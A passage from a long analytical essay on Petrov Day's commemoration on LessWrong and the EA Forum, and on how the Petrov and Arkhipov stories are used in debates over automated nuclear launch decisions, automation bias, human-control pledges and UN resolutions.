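The EA Forum did stop using the button. When Lizka reposted Yudkowsky's essay there in 2022, a reader called Ramiro remarked that "we're not playing Red Button anymore". The forum's 2023 event, *Petrov Day, nuclear risk, and related discussions*, consisted of question-and-answer sessions with Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, and Christian Ruhl, who researches global catastrophic risks for the charity Founders Pledge.

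LessWrong kept its button in 2022 but stopped choosing who could use it. Anyone with enough karma, the points users earn when others like their posts, could press it anonymously, and the amount required fell during the day. Users of the prediction market Manifold bet on whether the page would go down. Some worried that this gave people a reason to attack it, while others bought shares to make leaving the button alone more profitable. Somebody took the page down before the day was over. Anonymity had removed the threat to people's reputations, but the much larger number of people able to press the button would have made this outcome likely anyway.

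In 2023, LessWrong asked users which virtue of Petrov Day mattered most. It then tested some of them by giving them a chance to promote their choice without anyone else's agreement. This was closer to the unilateralist's curse than the red button had been, because someone who sincerely believed in a virtue might think imposing it would do good.

The 2024 event was an elaborate game with generals on two sides and players in Petrov's role. Pace (2024) reports in *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* that Arnold put a button on the front page for people to join, and that more than 300 did within about a day. Only those who joined risked losing their front page. Arnold, who had suggested the game, hoped this would give the generals an interesting decision "rather than a performative ritual". The game also gave someone the job of judging whether an attack was real, which earlier exercises had done only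 by accident.

The staff found it hard to come up with something better than that game. In *The Illustrated Petrov Day Ceremony*, Arnold (2025) explained that he had proposed dropping the destructive button and encouraging people to celebrate at home. LessWrong turned Babcock's readings into an animated web page that anyone could follow alone. Arnold thought the attempt to get more local groups to meet had not worked very well, partly because it coincided with other community events. One reader went through the web page in a hotel room between hours of work and called it the best Petrov Day project so far. Another disliked the ceremony's last line, which tells people that their candles "no longer symbolize anything" after they have spent so long giving them meaning.

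For 2026, LessWrong's index lists a new version of the ceremony's booklet, posted by a user called laniakea on 1 September. It lists no website exercise, but this is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, since the index also omits the illustrated ceremony of 2025. The new booklet suggests that at least some participants still prefer the candlelit ceremony.

### Restraint or judgement?

Ruby listed four virtues that the day should celebrate: avoiding actions that would destroy the world, using one's own judgement to avoid them even under pressure, not taking large and irreversible steps alone, and cooperating with others. He admitted that the second virtue conflicts with the third. His solution was that people should use their own judgement to avoid destructive actions, but never rely on it alone when taking them.

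This rule is useful because wrongly holding back is usually easier to correct than wrongly acting. Others can usually overrule a person who wrongly holds back, or that person can act later, but nobody can recall a launched missile. The rule also fits Habryka's argument that Petrov acted alone in relation to his local commanders but not in relation to humanity, since most people would have wanted him to do what he did. It works less well when doing nothing is also dangerous. In Babcock's ceremony, a reader acknowledges this by saying that failing to report a real launch could mean losing a nuclear war.

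The organisers also wanted evidence that members of the community could trust each other. Ruby imagined being able to say truthfully that LessWrong had found 1,000 people who would not take a destructive action when given the chance. A reader argued in 2019 that this would be useful because more people from the community would soon hold influential positions, particularly in AI, and might face similar choices.

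Ruby's goal was demanding. In 2019, 2020 and 2021, the organisers sent out 595 sets of codes, and one person used his. If each person in a group of 1,000 independently had a 1-in-595 chance of pressing the button, the chance that at least one would press it is 1 − (594/595)^1000, or about 81 per cent. This estimate is rough, because it rests on a single case and many recipients never opened their emails. But it explains why the organisers would have been impressed by a large group that left the button alone, and why a community cannot rely on its members being trustworthy on average.

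Critics thought the exercise rewarded the wrong behaviour. Gertler names Brigid Slipka and the user Linch among those who argued that it did not fit the spirit of Petrov's actions. A reader of Ruby's retrospective argued that Petrov had defied social pressure and risked his career. LessWrong's users, the reader said, faced social pressure and threats to their careers if they pressed the button, and so they "fall in line and do what they are told". Another reader added that nobody would have blamed Petrov or remembered his name if he had passed the warning on. The LessWrong organisers, however, publicly named the person who acted.

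Ruby replied that Petrov mattered most because he did not press the metaphorical button even though he could have. He thought the pressure Petrov faced made the decision more admirable but was not the main point. He also thought the holiday should cover everyone who held back during the Cold War, including leaders in the missile crisis. The critic answered that Stalin and Mao had not started a nuclear war either, and that Petrov was special because he got the answer right when he was uncertain and might suffer for it.

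The critic has the stronger argument. Almost anyone can leave a button alone when pressing it would bring only disgrace, so doing this shows little about how they would act if their colleagues were telling them to press it and their instruments seemed to justify it. One reader argued that the social pressure is still useful, because a strong community norm against destruction makes it easier for members to resist when they are somewhere with the opposite norm. The same reader pointed out that many conscientious objectors have come from strict religious communities. But this requires the community to teach the right norm and its members to recognise when it applies elsewhere.

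Both sides also relied on the standard version of the story, which misdescribes Petrov's role. The alarm went up the chain automatically, and his job was to assess it, but Ruby wrote that he chose not to relay it, and the critic wrote that he "abandoned his duty". A more accurate exercise would send people an alarming report and some conflicting evidence, then give them a few minutes to tell somebody else whether they believed the report. It would have no button and no order to disobey. Leong accidentally came closer to taking this test than any other participant from 2019 to 2021.

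Some people instead concluded from Leong's mistake that nobody should build such buttons. A reader wrote in 2020 that if 270 people can take down a site, so can anyone who can trick one of them. Others thought it strange to blame Leong more than the people who had written the code and emailed it to him. Gertler accepted part of this, writing that if somebody had taken down the EA Forum in 2021, its staff would have shared the responsibility because they had chosen to make it vulnerable. The organisers could reply that they were copying a world in which the weapons already exist, and that people who will have to live with them need practice. That argument justifies an exercise, but not one that puts people at risk who never agreed to take part.

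A few participants objected to unconditional restraint. One argued in 2020 that nuclear deterrence depends on an enemy believing that you will retaliate, so a person who has promised never to press the button invites an attack. Another replied that people should not actually launch, whatever they say in public, because warning systems fail and people lie. The disagreement came up again in 2025, when somebody teaching an AI-safety course divided the participants into two teams that could attack each other and would sometimes receive false alarms. One team attacked, and the other was eliminated after it did not respond.

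## Who uses the stories against automated launch decisions, and how?

Writers who argue against letting machines launch nuclear weapons usually tell the Petrov story and occasionally the Arkhipov story. Petrov's story appeals to them because it shows a person correctly doubting a computer's warning in 1983. Most of these writers want governments to promise that a human will make any launch decision. Others use the story to argue for more decision time, lower alert levels or the abolition of nuclear weapons. Governments have made several promises of human control, but the main American bill on the subject and the 2025 United Nations resolution mention neither man.

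### What would a machine have done?

Paul Scharre probably did more than anyone else to bring Petrov into the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. A former US Army Ranger, he led the Pentagon group that drafted the American policy on such weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His 2018 book *Army of None* begins, "On the night of September 26, 1983, the world almost ended." He tells the standard version of the story and credits humanity's survival to "a human 'in the loop.'" A machine in Petrov's place, he writes, "would have done whatever it was programmed to do", without understanding the consequences.

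Scharre's opening argument pairs Petrov's story with one from Afghanistan in 2004, where a girl of five or six walked around his sniper team's position and reported it to the Taliban by radio. The laws of war would have allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but none of them considered it. As with Petrov, Scharre asks what a machine would have done. He uses Petrov to show that some decisions require an understanding of the wider situation, and the girl to show that some require moral judgement.

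He does not conclude that governments should ban all autonomous weapons, and the policy he helped write doesn't ban them. He is firmer about nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, he said he would like the nuclear powers to agree on human control over decisions to use them, which he called "a really low bar to clear".

Scharre correctly reports that Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them the system was malfunctioning, an important fact that many writers get wrong. But he also writes that millions would die if Petrov "told Soviet command to fire nuclear missiles", which Petrov had no authority to do. Scharre also leaves out the automatic alert to the high command, so his readers will assume that the commanders knew nothing until Petrov called.

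AI and Faith's review of *Army of None* repeats the book's passage about telling Soviet command to fire. The review praises the opening as worthy of a thriller writer but finds the rest "a lot less interesting" because Scharre mostly writes like a policy analyst. This helps explain why people who want to discuss the definition of autonomy begin with Petrov's story.

In the podcast interview, Scharre said again that Petrov told his superiors about the malfunction. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, left out this detail when she then shortened the story in a post on the EA Forum. She wrote that protocol demanded that Petrov report the launches to his superiors, and "Petrov didn't do it." Her summary is closer to the popular version than to Scharre's account.

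Elsa Kania used the story this way at CNAS before Scharre did. In November 2017, two months after the obituaries, she called Petrov's decision "a potent reminder" of the risks of relying on machines. In CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), she wrote that an officer who simply trusted the warning system might have brought about "worldwide thermonuclear war". She was writing more broadly about armed forces adding AI to intelligence, surveillance and command, not only about launch decisions.

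*The New Fire*, a book about AI by Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, puts Petrov at the start of a passage called "The Dead Hand", the nickname of a partly automatic Soviet system for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed the leaders. The extract in Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction* says everything was "in Petrov's hands" and that the Soviet Union "would surely launch its own missiles in retaliation" if he reported an attack. Podvig thinks almost the opposite. The claim matters here because, if retaliation was certain, only Petrov's judgement could stop a faulty program from starting a nuclear war.

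Hannah Fry, who spoke at Petrov's award ceremony, uses him differently in *Hello World* (2018). *Computers tell us who to date, who to jail* (Worrall 2018) introduces the book as being about how much power algorithms have over our lives. Fry pairs Petrov's story with a 2015 roller coaster accident at Alton Towers, an English theme park. Engineers there overrode a safety system that had correctly stopped the ride because an empty carriage was on the track. Unlike Petrov's story, the accident shows that people can be wrong to overrule a machine.

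### Will the next officer trust the machine?

Some writers worry less that automation will replace the officer than that the officer who remains will trust it too much. The Future of Life Institute raised this in a podcast with Scharre and his colleague Michael Horowitz in September 2018, the month of Petrov's award. Introducing the episode, the institute praised Petrov for choosing human judgement over "the automated system in front of him" and asked whether the next officer in his position would be more likely to trust a machine that is more accurate and harder to understand.

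Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they have reason to doubt it. Petrov knew that his system was new and rushed. An officer whose system had been right for twenty years would have much less reason to hesitate. A promise to keep a human in the loop would not help if that human always agreed with the computer.

Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) describes Petrov as a human in the loop, but warns that it could be disastrous to assume that any person in, on or near the loop can oversee a complex system. The article criticises policymakers for adopting phrases such as "on the loop", which means that a person watches a machine and can step in, because these phrases move people further away from the decision. Other writers use Petrov to support the kind of reassurance that this article argues against.

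Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) applies the Petrov story to neural networks. Because people find it hard to explain how these systems reach a result, an officer might have no way to check a false warning, which "could have devastating consequences". The article also mentions the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 even though human operators were in the loop. It says Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol, but they reprimanded him for not keeping the log. This mistake makes the reprimand look like evidence that he saved the world by breaking the rules.

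Slovic and Lin argued in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (October 2026) that present-day AI could make nuclear war more likely through its effects on people. In their view, it could bury leaders in information, amplify their blind spots and speed up a crisis. By this argument, a country could keep its promise that only a human will decide on a launch and still become more dangerous.

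### More time, lower alert or no weapons

Petrov had only minutes to decide, so his story is useful to people who want leaders to have more time. But wanting more time is not always a reason to oppose AI. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that automation could be valuable if it gave decision-makers earlier and more reliable information. He also suggested giving officers in Petrov's position an AI system whose only task would be to make the case that an alarm is false. It might check whether somebody had loaded a training tape or launched a research rocket. In Petrov's case, he thought, it might have identified sunlight on the clouds as a possible cause. However, he thinks it unwise to ask an AI system for the probability of an attack.

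Advocates of lower alert levels draw a different conclusion from Petrov's false alarm. They argue that if missiles were not ready to launch immediately, nobody would have to judge a warning within minutes, whatever kind of computer gave it. NTI includes the false alarm in its material on weapons kept on hair-trigger alert. Bruce Blair, as well as Forden and colleagues, used Petrov's story to make this argument years before anyone applied the story to AI.

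NTI also includes Petrov in "Heroes and Hiccups", a collection of true stories about nuclear risk. Other entries cover a bear that nearly set off a war and cheating by people who handled nuclear codes. NTI links the collection to a resource on nuclear weapons for people who make films and television. Readers can conclude from the stories that people and machines both fail in unexpected ways, but NTI doesn't use Petrov there to call for a particular law on AI.

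In his memoir, former US defence secretary William Perry uses the false alarm to warn against "automated systems that are susceptible to failure and human beings who are fallible". Petrov, who said that a person can always make a mistake, would probably have agreed. Eric Bailey quotes the passage on a personal website, in a complaint about people handing their judgement over to AI, but Perry's point about human fallibility fits that complaint poorly. If people are also unreliable, keeping one in the loop cannot be the whole answer, and it makes more sense to reduce the number of weapons or the readiness to fire them.

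Abolition is the largest of the four demands. Beatrice Fihn made it at both Future of Life Award ceremonies. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* combines the demand for human control with a warning that more nuclear weapons "will not make anyone, anywhere, safer". Campaigners can consistently want both human control and abolition, but they use Petrov differently to argue for each. Those who want a human in the loop present him as the kind of person every country should have on duty, while abolitionists cite him as evidence that the world has been depending on finding such a person.

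A few writers tell the stories without demanding anything. In *Man and machine*, an article in the British Quaker magazine *The Friend*, D'Souza (2026) describes how Petrov pulled on his greatcoat and left for the base on an unusually cold evening. The magazine chose the quotation "He paused for a while to think."

The AI Incident Database lists the alarm as incident 27. Its reports on the alarm include Paste's *Happy 35th Anniversary to the Closest the World Has Come to Total* (2019), which spends far more space on Cold War hostility than on computers. It says that nuclear war could have begun in minutes if Petrov had followed his "marching orders". The Soviet software was nothing like a modern AI system, but the database's editors filed the article alongside accidents with self-driving cars and chatbots, so it now serves as evidence about AI.

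### Where is Arkhipov?

None of the passages above mentions Arkhipov, probably because his story doesn't involve a computer. In most accounts, the danger on B-59 came from the captain's temper, so the story offers no evidence that computers can't be trusted. A supporter of automation could even argue that a machine wouldn't have lost its temper.

Writers on AI can also use Kennedy, rather than Arkhipov, as their example from the missile crisis. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* discusses the crisis alongside Petrov's alarm, and describes how Kennedy chose a naval quarantine and private diplomacy with Khrushchev over more violent options. Kennedy's decisions are much better documented than anything Arkhipov said to Savitsky.

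Scharre told 80,000 Hours that adding autonomy to something like the Cuban Missile Crisis would make it "much more brittle". A government can tell a human officer to defend himself but not to start a war, he argued, and trust him to work out what this means. Savitsky, the captain of B-59, had roughly such instructions, along with oral advice that contradicted them. The B-59 case supports Scharre if Arkhipov's good sense made up for bad instructions, but the same vague instructions had put a frightened Savitsky in a position to order a nuclear torpedo readied.

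### What have governments promised?

Governments have promised to keep humans in control of several different things. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, so a promise that covers only the final launch decision would not keep a human in that job.

| Date | Text | What humans must control | Would it cover Petrov's job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" | Probably |
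| February 2023 | US declaration on military AI | The same actions for any state's "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons" | Probably |
| April 2023 | US bill on autonomous nuclear launch | Launching a nuclear weapon, and selecting or engaging its targets | No |
| 16 November 2024 | US-China affirmation | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| 1 December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Nuclear "command, control and communications systems" | Probably |

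The important word in the two earliest texts is "informing", because an officer who tells the leadership whether a warning is real is clearly informing a decision. France and the United Kingdom use almost the same wording. The sentence that China and the United States agreed on is much narrower. It would allow a computer to assess a warning and report an attack without anyone in Petrov's role, provided that a president then gave the order.

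The narrow sentence was still an achievement. Highfield recounts in *AI can't be trusted with nuclear weapons* that Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, had publicly called on China and Russia earlier in 2024 to match the American, British and French promises. China did so, at least for the final decision. Scharre considers the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi particularly significant and would like Russia to join it. He admits that such promises are difficult to verify, because inspectors cannot examine another country's nuclear software as easily as they can count its missile silos.

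### The American bill

The U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have barred spending federal money on using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". The bill defines this as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, introduced it on 26 April 2023. Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders joined Markey in the Senate.

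In a release reprinted by Framingham Source, Markey's office presented the bill as protection against "any future change in policy"; the sponsors were not trying to stop an existing programme. The Pentagon had already promised in a policy document to keep a human in the loop, but a later administration can drop such a promise much more easily than it can repeal a law.

The bill's findings mention neither Petrov nor Arkhipov. The sponsors supported the claim that machines lack judgement by citing a 2021 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, which argues that robots lack compassion, empathy and mercy. Markey said that humans alone should hold the power to launch nuclear weapons, "not robots" (MeriTalk, 2023). No evidence connects the Petrov story to the bill, though Markey may well have known it.

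Fox News reported that Markey also filed more than a dozen amendments to the annual defence authorisation bill, including one based on the launch bill. Congress never passed the original bill, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as defunct. Congress did put a milder statement, with no ban on spending, into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It says that American policy is that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action when carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

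### The United Nations votes

On 16 October 2025, Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta submitted a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls it the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with the subject. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, France, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States also voted no.

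The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) prints the Assembly's totals under the number of the committee's draft, so the two votes are easy to confuse.

The UN General Assembly's nonbinding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

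Several of the concerns in the preamble, including malfunctions, misleading outputs, automation bias and shorter response times, resemble the problems Petrov faced. The preamble mentions neither officer and uses no historical example. During the committee's debate, Mozambique warned that "most of today's safeguards predate the age of algorithmic warfare", as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* reports. A delegate may have told the Petrov story during the debate, but there is no evidence that it influenced the wording or anybody's vote.

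RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from a research school in Singapore, notes that all the nuclear powers abstained or voted against the resolution. These included China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, even though the resolution quotes their own promises of human control.

They may still oppose letting machines launch missiles. The American delegation objected that a companion resolution on military AI might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. A government can sincerely intend to keep humans in charge and still refuse to let other countries tell it how. But that refusal weakens the promises, since each government remains free to decide what human control requires.

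The companion resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the United Nations, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution led to a meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first of its kind under UN auspices. Limits on autonomous weapons in general also have broad support. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (Stop Killer Robots) reports that 45 more states voted for that resolution than for the nuclear one.

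The Assembly put AI in nuclear command and control on its 2026 agenda too. AI companies have also joined the discussion. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) shows Jason Pruet of OpenAI on a 14 July panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems, alongside arms-control specialists and two Nobel laureates.

### Putin tells the story

Vladimir Putin has used the Petrov story against automated launch decisions. On 1 October 2026, at the annual meeting of the Valdai Club, a forum where he often speaks about foreign policy, the Russian president described the false warning of five missiles. "Any algorithm would have classified this as an unambiguous reason" for a retaliatory strike, he said, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. An experienced officer had instead correctly suspected a fault.

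Putin accepted that people cannot match a machine's speed. Life.ru, a Russian news site, quotes him as saying that humans have other qualities, including instinct, intuition and the ability to make decisions that are not obvious but turn out to be the only right ones. Zvezda, the defence ministry's television channel, reported that he feared an AI in Petrov's place could have caused a full-scale nuclear war. He also called for the world to draw up timely rules on the use of AI, according to the newspaper Vzglyad.

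Putin's version leaves out the same things as most Western ones. It credits Petrov's intuition, although Petrov also had technical reasons. Vesti adds that Petrov chose not to start the procedure for a retaliatory strike, but he had no power to start it. Putin's term for the strike, *otvetno-vstrechny udar*, makes the claim even more doubtful. Russian officials now often use it for a launch while enemy missiles are in the air, but it is also the term for what Podvig calls launch under attack, which a false alarm alone could not have triggered.

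Putin also contradicted what his own government had said in 2006, when he was already president. Russia's mission to the United Nations denied then that a warning from a single system could lead to a nuclear strike. If that was true, an algorithm relying on one satellite could not have started a war. Moscow had played down Petrov's importance when his story made Soviet equipment look dangerous, but twenty years later Putin could present him as proof of the value of an experienced Russian officer.

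Russia's record at the United Nations fits the speech even less well. Ten months before Putin asked the world for rules on AI, his diplomats voted against the companion resolution on military AI. The month before that vote, they had opposed in committee the demand for human control over nuclear command and control.

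## Do the stories support keeping humans in launch decisions?

Petrov's story gives some support to keeping people in launch decisions. He had evidence that the computer apparently did not use, and he was free to contradict its warning. But a better program could have rejected the same alarm, and his success does not show that other officers would do as well. Arkhipov's story involves no automation, and the danger on B-59 came from a human commander.

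The argument that writers usually draw from Petrov has five premises:

1. A machine reported an attack that was not happening.
2. A person rejected the report.
3. A machine in that person's place would not have rejected it.
4. Machines will make such errors again.
5. People will catch them again.

If all five premises are true, a country that replaces its duty officers with software will eventually act on a false alarm that a person would have stopped. The first two are true of Petrov's night. Podvig says several command centres above Petrov's could also have rejected the alarm. This weakens the claim that Petrov saved the world, but hardly weakens the case for human judgement, since people staffed those centres too. The other three premises are less certain.

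### Would a simple rule have done the same?

The third premise is true of the Soviet software of 1983. Scharre is right that a machine does only what its programmers tell it to do, but the programmers could have written Petrov's reasoning into the software.

Petrov remarked that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. That reasoning could be written as a rule, such as treating any warning of fewer than 50 launches (an invented threshold) as a probable fault. A computer following this rule would have rejected the alarm at once, without needing courage.

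The designers had done nearly the reverse by having the software treat extra detections as confirmation. The right rule is easy to write after the mistake. An enemy could also exploit a fixed threshold by firing 49 missiles at the capital and the main command posts, and the software would dismiss the attack as a fault. Petrov's inference had the same weakness, but no enemy could have known in advance that he would make it.

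Waiting for radar is a better rule. The radars would have detected nothing, and the computer could have cancelled the warning about a quarter of an hour after the satellites raised it. But a state that always waits for radar loses most of the extra warning time its satellites provide. A state that plans to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards can accept that loss, but one that plans to launch on warning might have only a few minutes left.

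The missing streak on the monitors was Petrov's best evidence, and a program could in principle have looked for that too. So the third premise is false of machines in general, but it can be narrowed to the claim that a person can notice something relevant that nobody thought to put in the program.

### Why errors will recur

The fourth premise is the safest of the three. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says in *Strangelove redux* (Field 2019) that no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so anyone training an algorithm to recognise an attack has only simulated data. Such an algorithm might do well on every attack its designers imagined and still raise a false alarm when sunlight reflects off clouds at an unusual angle, as the Soviet warning system did in Petrov's case.

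Information also becomes less reliable when it matters most. In *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien (2019) pointed out that an adversary has every reason to feed false data to the other side's sensors before a crisis, and to attack that side's satellites and communications once fighting starts. He conceded that people would struggle with this too, but he saw no sign that a computer would do better.

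Some of a machine's errors come from the people who supply its data. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and its results contributed to the alarm over Able Archer. An officer who shared those fears would have been a poor check on the program's estimates.

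### Would the next officer catch the error?

Petrov believed that his colleagues would have reported an attack, though he was sometimes less sure. This is a reason to doubt the fifth premise, because if he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty that night, and a government cannot base a policy on that.

Researchers have tested other people for automation bias. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not believe an automatic engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they believed it anyway, and afterwards told the experimenters there had been other evidence when there had been none.

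*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer. The experimenters described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

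Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent among those who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those who knew a little, and 16 per cent among those who knew most. A little knowledge seems to produce the most deference. But switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than tossing a coin, so it may have been sensible for them to take advice.

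Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and education. They counted only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer for themselves:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
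| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to Petrov because it covers only cases where the machine was wrong. Even the public usually resisted the machine's advice in these cases. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often in response to a well-tested adviser as to one still in testing, while the comparison group treated the two almost the same. Petrov similarly gave less weight to a satellite system he knew was unfinished.

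These results give the fifth premise some support, but the cadets were identifying aircraft in a survey for a few bonus marks, with no siren and no superior on the telephone. Kahn and her colleagues also could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, which supports the worry about officers who get used to a reliable system.

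People also sometimes overrule computers that are right. In 1988 the combat system on the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, concluded that it wasn't one and shot it down. This case should be included when the Petrov story is used as proof that people should overrule computers.

Supporters of human control know about the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI and Nuclear Analysis and Recommendations* (2023) discusses "machine bias" as an obstacle to meaningful human control. Horowitz told Field that "the Petrov of the future" might not use his judgement, or might not exist.

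### One checker, two checkers

Adding a second person helps less if the two people make the same mistakes. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose each checker wrongly forwards 10 per cent of false alarms and wrongly stops 5 per cent of real warnings. With two checkers, a warning goes forward only if both accept it.

| Arrangement | False alarms passed on, per 1,000 | Real warnings stopped, per 1,000 |
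|---|---|---|
| One checker | 100 | 50 |
| Two independent checkers | 10 | about 98 |
| Two checkers who always make the same mistakes | 100 | 50 |

If two checkers each let through one in ten false alarms and their errors are independent, both will let through one in a hundred. If they always err together, two are no better than one. Most real pairs would fall somewhere in between. If 80 of every 1,000 false alarms have a cause that fools both checkers, and each checker also lets through 20 of the other 920 by chance, one checker alone lets through 100. Adding the second only reduces that to about 80, because it catches nearly all of the first checker's random mistakes but none of the shared ones.

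The Soviet software's five detections probably shared a cause, and an officer who sees only the computer's output will repeat its mistakes. Petrov was a useful check because he had other evidence. A promise to keep a human in the loop is therefore much more useful if that person has a source of information other than the machine.

### A human danger

The officers on B-59 had no computer to overrule, so the case is relevant to how officers share authority and how opponents communicate, but has little relevance to whether a person or a machine should decide.

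At least in the accounts by Ketov and Leonenko, Arkhipov was an independent checker because he was still on the bridge and could see that the Americans were signalling. If he had been below with Savitsky, he might have made the same mistake. Savitsky might not have needed his help if Washington's notice about the signals had reached the submarines.

A technical lock that only Moscow could open would also have stopped Savitsky, whether or not Arkhipov was aboard. Somebody could therefore cite B-59 in favour of more machinery, provided that the machinery can only prevent a launch and not start one.

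### What if the enemy expects hesitation?

One objection, suggested by the last column of the table, is that every extra check that stops false alarms may also stop real warnings. An enemy who expects officers to doubt their screens and leaders to hesitate might think a surprise attack could succeed.

Two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that shrinking warning times were a reason to automate. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine's missile about 15, but they feared that new hypersonic cruise missiles might leave only six minutes. They suggested that the president choose responses in advance and that an AI system then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. They also listed three alternatives: building forces that could survive a first strike,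 attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike, and placing American missiles close enough to put the enemy under the same time pressure.

Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024). Their system has a manual mode, in which it advises the president, and an automatic mode, which the president could switch on in a crisis and announce to the enemy. They also point out that American presidents, who now decide whether to launch, do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would have less than ten minutes to make a decision that he or she had never practised.

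To prevent errors, several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. As the numerical example shows, this safeguard is weak when the algorithms read the same satellite picture. They could all mistake sunlight for missiles, and nobody would step in because they agreed. Lowther and McGiffin's other safeguard, checking satellite data against radar, is much better.

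Their critics mostly disputed the need for such a system. O'Brien argued that Russia's new glide vehicle is slower over a long route than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give leaders more warning. He wrote that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington were a real danger, but had been one for decades. He preferred mobile command posts, sealed orders for submarine captains, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft. Horowitz told Field that a country able to retaliate after an attack doesn't need to worry as much about speed. Peter W. Singer of the think tank New America told Motherboard that some of the pair's ideas were good, but others crossed into "bad science fictionland".

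Lowther and McGiffin reply that if the United States retaliates only after an attack, many Americans will already have died. This is true, but launching sooner would not save the people under the incoming warheads. It might save some missiles, and the threat of an early launch might discourage the attack. The choice therefore depends largely on how many weapons would survive. If enough submarines are safely at sea, an officer can doubt a warning for ten minutes without making retaliation any less certain.

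There is some evidence that automation makes threats more persuasive. Schwartz and Horowitz build on the strategist Thomas Schelling's comparison of a nuclear crisis to two drivers speeding towards each other. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing a launch decision to a computer might put the same pressure on an opponent to back down.

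*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises an experiment on whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more effective, with more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. When a computer would carry out the threat automatically, members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe it. The politicians were nine points more willing to back down, though on average they did not find the automated threat more believable.

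Automation here helped an aggressor, which is awkward for anyone who defends it as a deterrent. Schwartz and Horowitz still advise NATO countries against automation because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and automation bias. In the 2025 paper, they cite Petrov's case as an example of malfunction but repeat the mistaken claim that he did not report the warning.

### People in the Perimeter system

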